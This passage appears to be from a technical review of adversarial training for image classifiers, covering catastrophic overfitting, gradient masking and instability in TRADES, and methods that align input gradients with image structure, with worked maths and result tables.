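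On PathMNIST, the adaptive step size mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random choice of each pixel's step lowered it only to 45.35%. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step almost throughout training. The sign step then has a root-mean-square size of about 1.15ε per pixel, larger than a plain FGSM step, yet training did not collapse, so shorter steps cannot be the only way to prevent collapse. Varying the step sizes may help single-step training on CIFAR-10, even though PGD training does not need varied perturbations.

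### Weight drift and averaged weights

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looks for the cause in the path of the weights during training. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its claims need independent confirmation. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using plain FGSM with a bound of 8/255, saving the current weights and their exponential moving average, which gives recent weights more influence, every 100 batches.

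Within 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's perturbations and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The network with averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout. In more frequent measurements, a similar cosine had already fallen from 0.79 to 0.32 in the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, a warning that is missed when measuring only once per epoch.

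Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. After the collapse, moving along this path removed 69–77% of the robustness under PGD-10 but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%. He concludes that the weights drift in directions that hardly change the training loss, so training does not push them back.

The path may be less flat than the percentage suggests, because the training setup smoothed the labels with α = 0.4. With ten classes, a perfect fit then has a loss of 1.44 and a uniform guess has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss included this smoothing, a 7.5% change would cover at least an eighth of the range between these values. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the FGSM loss fall when their four-filter network collapsed, which suggests that training can favour the collapsed weights.

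Pan's safeguard relies on the stability of averaged weights. After each epoch, the method measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, the method replaces the current weights with the averaged ones and continues training. The eight-point threshold lies between the largest drop in healthy runs (6.5 points) and the smallest first drop in a collapse (9.6 points). The method allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart.

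The safeguard needs a training method whose averaged weights remain robust. Pan combines it with single-step training that also penalises differences between the clean and perturbed logits. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets, none of the four collapsed. The table compares the average accuracy under AutoAttack with published benchmark results for other methods:

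| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM training | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% |
| PGD training | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% |

ELLE's CIFAR-10 results had a standard deviation of 25 points, so at least one run probably collapsed. Teymourian and colleagues, by contrast, found that ELLE stayed robust on harder datasets but needed much more computation or memory than the fastest methods.

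The resets explain only part of these results. They occurred in one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and never on CIFAR-100, where the gain comes from the underlying training method. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest of the faster methods. Four successful runs are also weak evidence because, as Pan notes, they are consistent with a collapse rate of up to 53%. In one collapsed run without resets, validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the safeguard could not have detected the collapse.

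With plain FGSM training, the safeguard reached only 38.34%, no better than the benchmark's own weight averaging. Pan explains that the drift is biased here, so it shifts the average too. This weakens the explanation that the weights drift aimlessly, because he measured the flat path in plain FGSM training. A consistent bias suggests that something in training pushes the weights toward the collapse.

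### The loss factor or the Jacobian

Pan suggests that a saturated loss factor contributes to the collapse. If a change in the last layer enlarges the logit gaps without changing any decision, training does little to prevent it, and attacks with few steps stall. Such saturation could hide a loss of robustness but cannot cause one, because the network's decisions stay the same, even on perturbed images.

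His experiment also shows little sign of saturation. With smoothed labels, the network fits its targets best when the true class has a probability of 0.64, a logit gap of only 2.8. At that probability, the absolute values of the entries of p − y still add up to 0.72. Shortly before the collapse, the median logit gap was 1.02 for validation images that lost their robustness early and 1.62 for the others.

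The drop in gradient alignment seems to come from the Jacobian. With two classes, confidence changes only the length of the input gradient, so the cosine between two input gradients depends only on the Jacobian. With more classes, the loss factor can also change the gradient's direction by shifting its weight between wrong classes.

Abnormal adversarial examples, whose loss is lower after the FGSM step than before it, give a stricter test of whether a ReLU network's Jacobian changes along the step. The cross-entropy loss is convex in the input wherever the network is linear, so a step that initially raises the loss cannot lower it later within the same linear region. An FGSM step that produces an abnormal example must therefore have crossed a switching point where the Jacobian changed. This holds for any number of classes and any level of confidence. The rise and fall in the loss that Teymourian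 and colleagues observed also requires such a change.

Two other observations do not fit a vanishing gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari found that the gradient norm increased at the start of the collapse, whereas saturation would shrink it. PGD, which follows gradients of the same loss, reduced accuracy to 0.0% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment. By contrast, PGD with cross-entropy failed against the overconfident classifiers described earlier because their gradients were almost all zero.

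A direct test would be to save the network every few batches during the collapse and compute three quantities at both x and x + η: the confidence p_y, the cross-entropy gradient, and the gradient of the margin z_k − z_y. The rival class k must be the same at both points so that the margin's loss factor is constant.

| Result during the collapse | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The cosines of both gradients fall | The Jacobian turns |
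| Only the cosine of the cross-entropy gradients falls | The loss factor shifts between rival classes |
| Both cosines stay high, but p_y approaches 1 and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes | The loss factor saturates |

The gradients should be computed in at least 32-bit precision, and any that round to zero should be counted separately because their cosine is undefined. A further check would be to attack the same networks with a single sign step on the margin loss. If this attack succeeds where ordinary FGSM fails, the loss factor caused FGSM's failure. If it also fails while PGD succeeds, the gradient must change direction within the perturbation bound.

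Saturation could still help explain why training does not recover, because FGSM examples have little influence on the weights once the network classifies them confidently. In that case, the Jacobian would start the collapse and the loss factor would help it persist. Smoothed labels should weaken the loss factor's effect, so comparing recovery with and without smoothing would test this explanation.

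## Unstable training with the TRADES loss

Training with the TRADES loss can fail less visibly than single-step training, whose collapse immediately lowers accuracy under PGD-10. Some TRADES runs end with unusually high accuracy under PGD-10 and unusually low accuracy under AutoAttack, while other runs with the same settings end normally. A single overly crude step cannot be the cause, because TRADES perturbs its training images in ten steps.

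### A separate term for robustness

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES to control how much clean accuracy a network gives up for robustness. It splits the inputs a classifier gets wrong under attack into two groups: those it gets wrong even without an attack, and those it otherwise gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Reducing one group can enlarge the other. In the paper's toy example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates from one interval of length ε to the next. A classifier that follows the labels makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but an attacker can fool it on all of them. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

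TRADES minimises

L(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p ‖ p′)

where L is the cross-entropy on the clean image, and p and p′ are the predicted probabilities for the clean and perturbed images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_k p_k log(p_k / p′_k), is zero when the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the weight of the robustness term.

On CIFAR-10, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network trained with β = 6 had 56.61% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 47.04% for the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered the larger network's accuracy only to 56.43%. Its accuracy was 70.14% on adversarial examples made for another adversarially trained network, so those examples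 were weaker than the direct attack. Neither result suggested gradient masking. β = 6 became a common choice, and Teymourian and colleagues still used it for their TRADES baseline in 2026.

### The loss factor of the KL term

If the clean prediction p is held fixed, the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy with p as the label, minus a constant. Its loss factor with respect to the perturbed logits is therefore p′ − p, and its input gradient is Jᵀ(p′ − p), where J is the Jacobian at the perturbed image. At the clean image, p′ equals p, so the gradient is zero however large the Jacobian is. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise with standard deviation 0.001 to each pixel before the attack's first sign step.

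Let u be the change in the logits. Substituting the softmax formula gives

KL(p ‖ p′) = log Σ_k p_k exp(u_k) − Σ_k p_k u_k

The terms of first order in u cancel, and what remains is, to leading order, half the variance of the entries of u when class k has probability p_k. For a small perturbation u is about Jδ, so

KL(p ‖ p′) ≈ ½ δᵀJᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jδ

The matrix is the part of the input Hessian that comes from the softmax. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, a 2026 preprint, shows that KL(p′ ‖ p) has the same leading term, so the attack's gradient at the clean image would still be zero if the two distributions were swapped.

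For two classes, the leading term is ½p(1 − p) times the squared change in the logit gap. The KL term therefore penalizes differences between the rows of the Jacobian, and changes shared by all logits do not affect it. The penalty also shrinks as the model becomes more confident. The same change in the logit gap produces a penalty about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. The penalty does not depend on the label, so it shrinks just as much when the model is confidently wrong.

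An exact identity connects the KL term to ordinary adversarial training:

L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y) = (p − y)ᵀu + KL(p ‖ p′)

In the worked example, an FGSM step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.0654, of which 0.0582 is the first-order term and 0.0072 is the KL divergence. Adversarial training penalises the whole increase, whereas TRADES drops the first-order term, which contains the label, and multiplies the KL divergence by β.

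### Perturbations that raise confidence

The term that TRADES drops also indicates the direction in which an attacker should perturb the image. The second-order form has the same value for δ and −δ, although one may move the image toward the decision boundary and the other away from it.

In the worked example with a bound of 0.5, the perturbation (−0.5, 0.5) reaches the decision boundary and produces a KL divergence of 0.216. The opposite perturbation raises the probability of the true class from 0.80 to 0.94 but still produces a KL divergence of 0.124. The KL gradient pushes the image further from its clean position on whichever side the attack started, so about half of the random starts end at the harmless perturbation.

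Overconfidence makes this much worse. With logits ten times larger, the KL divergence is 0.69 if the attack reaches the decision boundary and 0.000004 if it goes the other way. The KL term therefore penalises an overconfident but fragile classifier in the first case, but makes it look almost perfectly stable in the second.

The theory behind TRADES does not have this ambiguity. Its bound is proved for two classes, with a robustness term φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ), where f is a score whose sign gives the predicted class. When φ is the logistic loss, this term has a nonzero gradient that points toward the decision boundary at every clean image off the boundary. Zhang and colleagues describe the multiclass extension, which uses the KL term, as a heuristic.

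A linear model exaggerates the problem, because a deep network's Jacobian changes during the attack and this may reverse the attack's direction. Counting the training perturbations that raise the probability of the true class would show how often the problem occurs in practice.

### Same settings, different seeds

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and changed only the random seed. Two of the runs ended as follows:

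| Run | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.41% | 20.27% | 4.14 points |
| Unstable | 28.72% | 10.42% | 18.30 points |

Anyone selecting a network by its accuracy under PGD-10 would pick the unstable one, which is only about half as robust.

AutoAttack could be stronger than PGD even without gradient masking, because its gradient-based attacks take more steps and use other losses. The gradient-free Square Attack gives clearer evidence of masking. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if the network's scores move toward a mistake. This random search should normally do worse than PGD, so if it succeeds on many images where PGD fails, masked gradients are the likely reason.

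Unstable runs were more frequent with a smaller β, smaller batches or a larger learning rate, and on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. A smaller β increases the relative weight of the clean loss, which does not keep the network smooth around its training images. Small batches and large learning rates make the weight updates noisier. Estimating these frequencies takes many runs because the seed alone can determine whether a run is unstable.

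### Detecting masking during training

Running AutoAttack throughout training would take too long, so Li and colleagues used cheaper measurements of the attack itself. One is the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If g is the input gradient at the perturbed image x + δ, then under an L∞ bound

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − δᵀg

This is a linear estimate of how much more the attack could raise the loss within the bound. It is zero if every pixel with a nonzero gradient has already moved by ε in the direction of its gradient. A large value means that the attack stopped at a point where, judging by the gradient, it could still raise the loss considerably.

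The other measurement, step-wise gradient cosine similarity, compares the directions of the input gradients at different steps of PGD. As with gradient alignment, low values mean that the gradient changes direction within the bound.

These measurements respond differently to the two factors of the gradient. FOSC cannot exceed 2ε‖g‖₁, so a saturated classifier with a vanishing gradient would have a FOSC near zero and show no sign of masking. A high FOSC therefore rules out the kind of masking that defensive distillation produces. It suggests that the gradient is large enough to follow but changes within the bound, which the cosine can confirm. Li and colleagues concluded from these and related measurements that gradient masking causes the overestimated robustness.

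Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, which prompted Li and colleagues to look for a way to trigger the recovery. They recommend monitoring FOSC during training and adding Gaussian noise to the input images when it exceeds a threshold. The alternatives are to choose safer settings or restart the run from scratch. The noise may help for the same reason as in label smoothing, but FOSC also has the same weakness as a test of robustness, so a lower value still needs to be confirmed with AutoAttack.

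### Spikes in the weight gradient and the decoupled KL loss

In the unstable runs, the gradient of the KL term with respect to the weights also showed sudden spikes. This gradient has two parts, because a weight affects the predictions for both the clean and the perturbed image. For a single weight w and a fixed perturbation, it is

(p′ − p)ᵀ ∂z′/∂w + qᵀ ∂z/∂w

where z and z′ are the clean and perturbed logits, and

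q_j = p_j Σ_k p_k [(z_j − z_k) − (z′_j − z′_k)]

The absolute values of the entries of p′ − p sum to at most 2. The entries of q have no such limit, because they grow with the change in the logit gaps. While the attack fails to change the prediction, both p′ − p and q are small and the KL term hardly affects the weights. If the attack then succeeds on many images in one batch, both can become large at once. This would produce a spike, and the large update might also explain why some runs leave the masked state.

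Cui, Zhu and colleagues use the same split to redesign the loss in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*. They prove that training with the KL divergence is equivalent to training with the decoupled KL loss, the sum of a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy. The squared error compares the logit gaps of the two predictions, weighting the gap between classes j and k by p_j p_k, and its gradient is the part with q. The cross-entropy uses the clean probabilities as soft labels, and its gradient is the part with p′ − p.

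The squared error has little effect on confident predictions because its weights p_j p_k are small for them. With two classes, the weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Cui and colleagues therefore use a smoother weighting and include information about each class as a whole, so that the loss depends less on individual images. They also let the squared error train both predictions. In the ordinary KL loss, the squared error trains only the first, so it has no effect in knowledge distillation, where the first prediction comes from a fixed teacher network.

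Cui and colleagues report that their changes ease convergence for classes with high predicted probabilities, and that the new loss achieved the best robustness on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time. These results are evidence of higher robust accuracy, but showing that masked runs become less common would require repeated training with different seeds.

### The attack or the settings

*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature synthesis with an automated tool for robustness testing, cites Li and colleagues as evidence that TRADES masks gradients under particular choices of batch size, β and learning rate. The frequencies of unstable runs support this description, but the settings cannot be the only cause, because the same settings produced both a regular and an unstable run.

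The strongest evidence against the loss design is that the instability disappeared when Li and colleagues replaced the KL attack with a PGD attack that uses the true label. Adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to tolerate small harmful changes to its weights, did not remove it. This suggests that the way TRADES searches for perturbations makes the failure possible, while the training settings determine how often it happens. The missing first-order term is a plausible cause, because a label-based attack has a useful gradient from the first step and does not depend on which side of the input the noise falls. The experiment does not confirm this explanation, because a label-based attack may also find stronger perturbations in ten steps.

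*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) keeps the KL divergence but adds the label back to the attack. It generates adversarial examples by maximising the sum of the cross-entropy on the perturbed image and the KL divergence from the clean prediction. By the identity above, this sum equals the clean loss plus (p − y)ᵀu plus twice the KL divergence, so the method is a cross-entropy attack with extra weight on curvature. Its gradient at the clean image is the ordinary input gradient. The stated reason for combining the terms is to prevent "pseudo-attacks" that leave the order of the class probabilities unchanged. The harmless perturbation in the worked example is such a pseudo-attack, but in that case the KL term produces it and the cross-entropy term would prevent it.

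Another experiment seems to favour the TRADES loss. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) trained models on random labels. Standard adversarial training with PGD failed to converge, but TRADES reached nearly 100% training accuracy, and the same happened across several datasets, architectures and types of perturbation. The paper attributes the difference to unstable gradients in standard adversarial training and finds that TRADES has relatively stable gradients because of its adversarial loss.

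This result concerns the optimisation of the weights, whereas Li and colleagues studied whether the attack accurately measures the trained network's robustness. Standard adversarial training must fit each random label at the worst point near the image, and the resulting weight updates can conflict. TRADES fits the label only at the clean image and penalises nearby predictions that differ from the prediction there. This separation also means that the KL attack has no gradient to follow at the clean image, so a loss that is easier to optimise may also be easier to minimise with a network that resists only the attack used in training.

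## Training input gradients to resemble images

The penalties described so far limit the size of a gradient or its change between nearby points. Other methods train the gradient's direction, because the gradients of robust networks look different from those of ordinary ones. When displayed as a picture, an ordinary network's input gradient looks like noise, while an adversarially trained network's gradient shows the outlines of objects in the image. Researchers call gradients that show these outlines perceptually aligned.

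Other kinds of robust training also produce input gradients that resemble images. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found them under randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by adding random noise to its inputs. The usual test is to change an image until the network gives a chosen class a high score. With an ordinary network the result is a grainy version of the original image, but with a robust network it resembles the chosen class.

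This test relies on visual judgement. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues instead measured how closely gradients follow edges. They computed the edge strength at each pixel from the horizontal and vertical changes in the image, then correlated the logarithm of edge strength with the logarithm of the gradient's magnitude. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the average correlation for the loss gradient was −0.44 for an ordinary Swin-B and +0.57 for an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network's gradients tended to be larger in the flat parts of the image.

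### Why one logit's gradient can look like anything

Many of these studies use the gradient of a single logit, which is one row of the prediction Jacobian, instead of the gradient of the loss. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes each logit's gradient but not the predictions or the loss gradient, because the softmax is shift-invariant.

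If the desired direction in the worked example is (1, 1), the three logit gradients have cosines of 0.71, 0.71 and −1 with it. Adding (10, 10) to every row of the weights raises all three cosines above 0.99 without making the classifier any harder to attack. Similarly, one could add the same function to every logit of a fragile image classifier, choosing a function whose gradient at each training image is a large multiple of that image's outlines. All the logit gradients would then resemble images, but the classifier would be just as fragile. Image-like logit gradients therefore don't guarantee robustness, although training a network to have them might still tend to make it robust.

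Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why logit gradients have any visible structure if they can be arbitrary. They interpret exp(z_k) as an unnormalised probability density for images of class k, so the gradient of z_k points toward images more typical of that class. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes how probable the image is overall, but not which class is most probable.

To test this reading, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks on CIFAR-100 with score matching, which fits the gradients of a model's log-density to those of the real data. The better the fit, the more structured the gradients became. Score matching lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. They conjecture that it may have effects similar to adversarial training, partly because its objective also penalises the gradient norm, but they did not test this.

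### Gradients and the image manifold

Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values. Researchers often picture them as a curved surface, called the image manifold, inside the space of all these combinations. The input gradient at an image then has one part along the manifold, toward other realistic images, and one part perpendicular to it.

Li, Cheng and colleagues argue in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* that ordinary networks are fragile because most of their gradient is perpendicular to the manifold of real images. If a function is zero everywhere on the manifold, adding it to a classifier's output doesn't change accuracy on real images, but it can make the output change steeply just off the manifold. Such a function can therefore affect robustness, unlike one added equally to all logits.

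Li and colleagues approximated the manifold by the 300 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, which contain 97% of the variation. In an ordinary DenseNet, these directions held only 4.0% of the gradient's squared length, less than the 9.8% expected for a random direction. The share was highest after the first epoch and then fell. The researchers attribute the decline to small-scale features that help the network classify images but are easy for an attacker to change. For example, if two classes differ by 2 units in one feature and by 0.1 in another, and either feature separates them perfectly, an attacker needs only a twentieth of the perturbation to defeat a classifier that uses the second.

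Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, offer a similar explanation. They used a generative model to estimate how far adversarial examples lie from the manifold on three small image datasets. Examples made for adversarially trained networks were closer to it, especially when training used stronger attacks. They excluded failed attacks because a saturated loss can leave the image unchanged. They conjecture that an ordinary network's decision boundary is tilted along directions in which the data vary little, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. They checked this directly only on a two-dimensional toy dataset.

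*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains image-like gradients by off-manifold robustness, which means that a model's outputs change less when an image moves off the manifold than when it moves along it. To first order, this is the same as the gradient lying mostly along the manifold. Kim and colleagues' conjecture suggests why robust training would produce such a gradient.

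The effect on robustness follows from the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap. If the gradient of the margin makes an angle θ with the manifold and its part along the manifold has length a, its full length is a/cos θ. The distance to the decision boundary is then about

(logit gap) · cos θ / a

so a perpendicular part shortens this distance. Li and colleagues tried to remove that part by projecting the training images onto the 300 directions and adding random noise in the next ten. The table compares the resulting DenseNet with an ordinary one and one trained with TRADES. The last column gives the average L2 perturbation that an attack needed.

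| Training | Clean error | Gradient share in the 300 directions | Gradient norm | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.92% | 4.0% | 0.248 | 0.090 |
| Projection and noise | 16.53% | 94.2% | 0.060 | 0.308 |
| TRADES | 21.22% | 41.6% | 0.009 | 0.664 |

Since cos θ is roughly the square root of the share, the change in direction alone should multiply the distance by about 4.9 with projection and noise and by 3.2 with TRADES. The measured factors were 3.4 with projection and noise and 7.4 with TRADES. TRADES must therefore also reduce the slope along the manifold relative to the logit gap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not cover robustness along the manifold.

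### Training logit gradients toward class images

These results suggest that robust training produces image-like gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse. They trained networks on clean images with the loss

L + λ Σ_k [1 − cos(∇z_k, g_k)]

where g_k is a target direction for the gradient of logit k. The simplest targets point from the image x toward a representative r_k of class k, such as a training image or the class average. They also extracted targets from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The penalty does not depend on the length of the gradients.

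A classifier with logits z_k = −½‖x − r_k‖² meets the simple targets exactly, because the gradient of z_k is r_k − x. It assigns each image to the nearest representative. The term −x is common to all logits and cancels in the loss gradient, which becomes

∇ₓL = Σ_{k≠y} p_k (r_k − r_y)

In this classifier, the loss gradient therefore points from the true class's representative toward those of the other classes. A function shared by all logits could not match these targets exactly, because the targets differ between classes.

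Ganz and colleagues report robustness comparable to that of adversarial training, and better results when training data were scarce or when they trained vision transformers from scratch. Adding the penalty to adversarial training or TRADES improved robustness by up to 5.25%. The benefit may not extend to larger problems, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe the gains on TinyImageNet as small.

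### Aligning gradients with image edges

On the full ImageNet dataset, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a simpler target, the edge strength of the image. At each training step, they picked a class at random, favouring those to which the network gave higher probability, and penalised one minus the cosine between the gradient of that class's logit and the edge strength. Their loss had no penalty on the gradient's norm. The table shows the results for Swin-B, with AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. The last two columns give the correlations with edge strength.

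| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Logit gradient | Loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Edge alignment | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 | +0.39 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial, PGD-3 | 77.20% | 56.12% | +0.56 | +0.57 |

Edge alignment reached about 62% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training without using any perturbed images. This is strong evidence that the alignment penalty changed more than how the gradients look. However, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran their additional checks for gradient masking only on the model trained with the norm penalty.

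The edge target is the same for every class, so the network could match it by adding the same function to every logit, without becoming robust. Some of the alignment may come from such a function. The edge-trained model has the highest correlation for logit gradients but a lower one for the loss gradient, where gradients shared by all logits cancel.

Two variants failed. In tests on a ResNet-50 with GELU activations, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried to align the loss gradient and the saliency map, which keeps only the largest absolute value of the logit gradient at each pixel:

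| What they aligned with the edges | Cosine reached | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | – | 75.05% | 1.04% |
| Logit gradient | 0.74 | 57.51% | 25.46% |
| Saliency map | 0.96 | 74.43% | 2.80% |
| Loss gradient | 0.00 | 74.21% | 1.21% |
| Nothing (adversarial training) | – | 59.38% | 38.22% |

The saliency maps matched the edges almost perfectly, but the underlying gradients often changed sign from one pixel to the next, and the network stayed fragile. Gradients can therefore concentrate on an object's outline without the network becoming more robust.

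Training never raised the cosine above zero for the loss gradient. This is probably because edge strength is never negative, so the loss on every image would have to rise when the pixels along its edges brighten. For a classifier of cats and dogs, brighter edges would have to favour "dog" in pictures of cats and "cat" in pictures of dogs, even when the pictures are similar. Logit gradients avoid this conflict because both logits can rise together.

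### Alignment or a smaller Jacobian

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the edge result as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness, because their penalty acts only on the gradient's direction. But the gradient's norm can still change during training, and they don't report the norm or the logit gaps for the edge-trained model.

The first-order rise in the loss depends on the gradient's dual norm, not on whether the gradient looks like the image. For L∞ attacks, the dual norm is the L1 norm, which is about 3.2 times smaller for a gradient concentrated in a tenth of the pixels than for an evenly spread one with the same L2 norm. Aligning the gradient with edges could help directly by concentrating it in fewer pixels, but this reduction is small compared with the factor of about 100 between the L1 norms of the ordinary and adversarially trained Swin-B. Any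 further gain must come from a smaller gradient gap relative to the logit gap, or from gradients that change less within the perturbation bound. Smaller changes in the gradient are plausible because a slightly perturbed image has nearly the same edges as the original, so gradients that follow the edges in both images would also align with each other.

Three experiments would help to separate these explanations:

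1. Measure the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap in the ordinary and edge-trained models. If edge training leaves the ratio unchanged, a smaller Jacobian cannot explain the robustness.
2. Train another model with a norm penalty, adjusted to give the same ratio as edge training. If its accuracy under AutoAttack is also about 35%, the gradient's direction adds little beyond its effect on the ratio.
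3. Align the gradients with the edges of an unrelated image. If this works equally well, resemblance to the input is not the cause.

### Gradient-feature alignment

*DeepDefense* uses a cosine penalty to align the loss gradient with the image itself, so that only perturbations along the image affect the loss to first order. It uses the same kind of penalty to align the gradients at the next layers with those layers' inputs. The paper argues that perturbations along the image mostly strengthen or weaken features that are already there. But an attacker can still perturb the image in that direction, and alignment alone does not shorten the gradient.

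The paper tests a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images that all the compared models classify correctly. It reports these accuracies under attack:

| Attack | Undefended | PGD-trained | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| APGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Square Attack | 8.13% | 27.90% | 57.25% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.00% | 28.04% | 19.35% |
| AutoAttack | 86.34% | 87.53% | 86.54% |

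The AutoAttack results cannot be right, because AutoAttack includes targeted APGD, which by itself reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero. The paper omits the settings of the individual attacks, so comparing models within a row is safer than comparing attacks within a column. DeepDefense is 50 points ahead of PGD training under plain PGD but nine points behind under targeted APGD, which suggests gradient masking. Its lead under Square Attack may reflect some real robustness, but a random search can also fail against a fragile network.

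The alignment also generalises poorly. In the first layer, the average cosine was about 0.94 on training images but 0.54 on test images. The paper suggests data augmentation as a remedy.

### The stability of saliency maps

People also use logit gradients to explain a network's decisions, and a useful explanation should not change much when the image barely changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training made saliency maps sparser and more stable under random noise on three image datasets. But relative output stability, which compares the change in a map with the change in the logits, worsened. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 2.33 to 2.55 (lower is better).

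This measure may be biased against robust networks. Their logits change little under small perturbations, so the same relative change in the map produces a worse score. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can also change the score without changing any prediction, because the maps use the gradient of a single logit.

Bhusal and colleagues improved the stability of adversarially trained networks by blurring the values in an early layer. In a study with 65 graduate students, 58% preferred the resulting maps, compared with 27% for plain adversarial training and 15% for ordinary training. Accuracy under PGD attack on CIFAR-10 was 53.9% with blurring and 54.3% without it, so maps that people find clearer don't necessarily come from a more robust classifier.

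*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* avoids the ambiguity of single logits by using the gradient of a class's negative log-probability, which is the cross-entropy gradient for that class. It stabilises these gradients by training with a large learning rate, which favours regions where the loss curves less with respect to the weights. Under idealised assumptions, the paper proves that this also lowers the largest curvature with respect to the input. Penalising curvature explicitly takes about four times as much computation. The benefit often does not extend to explanations based on a transformer's attention weights, because the softmax that normalises those weights imposes its own limit on their stability.
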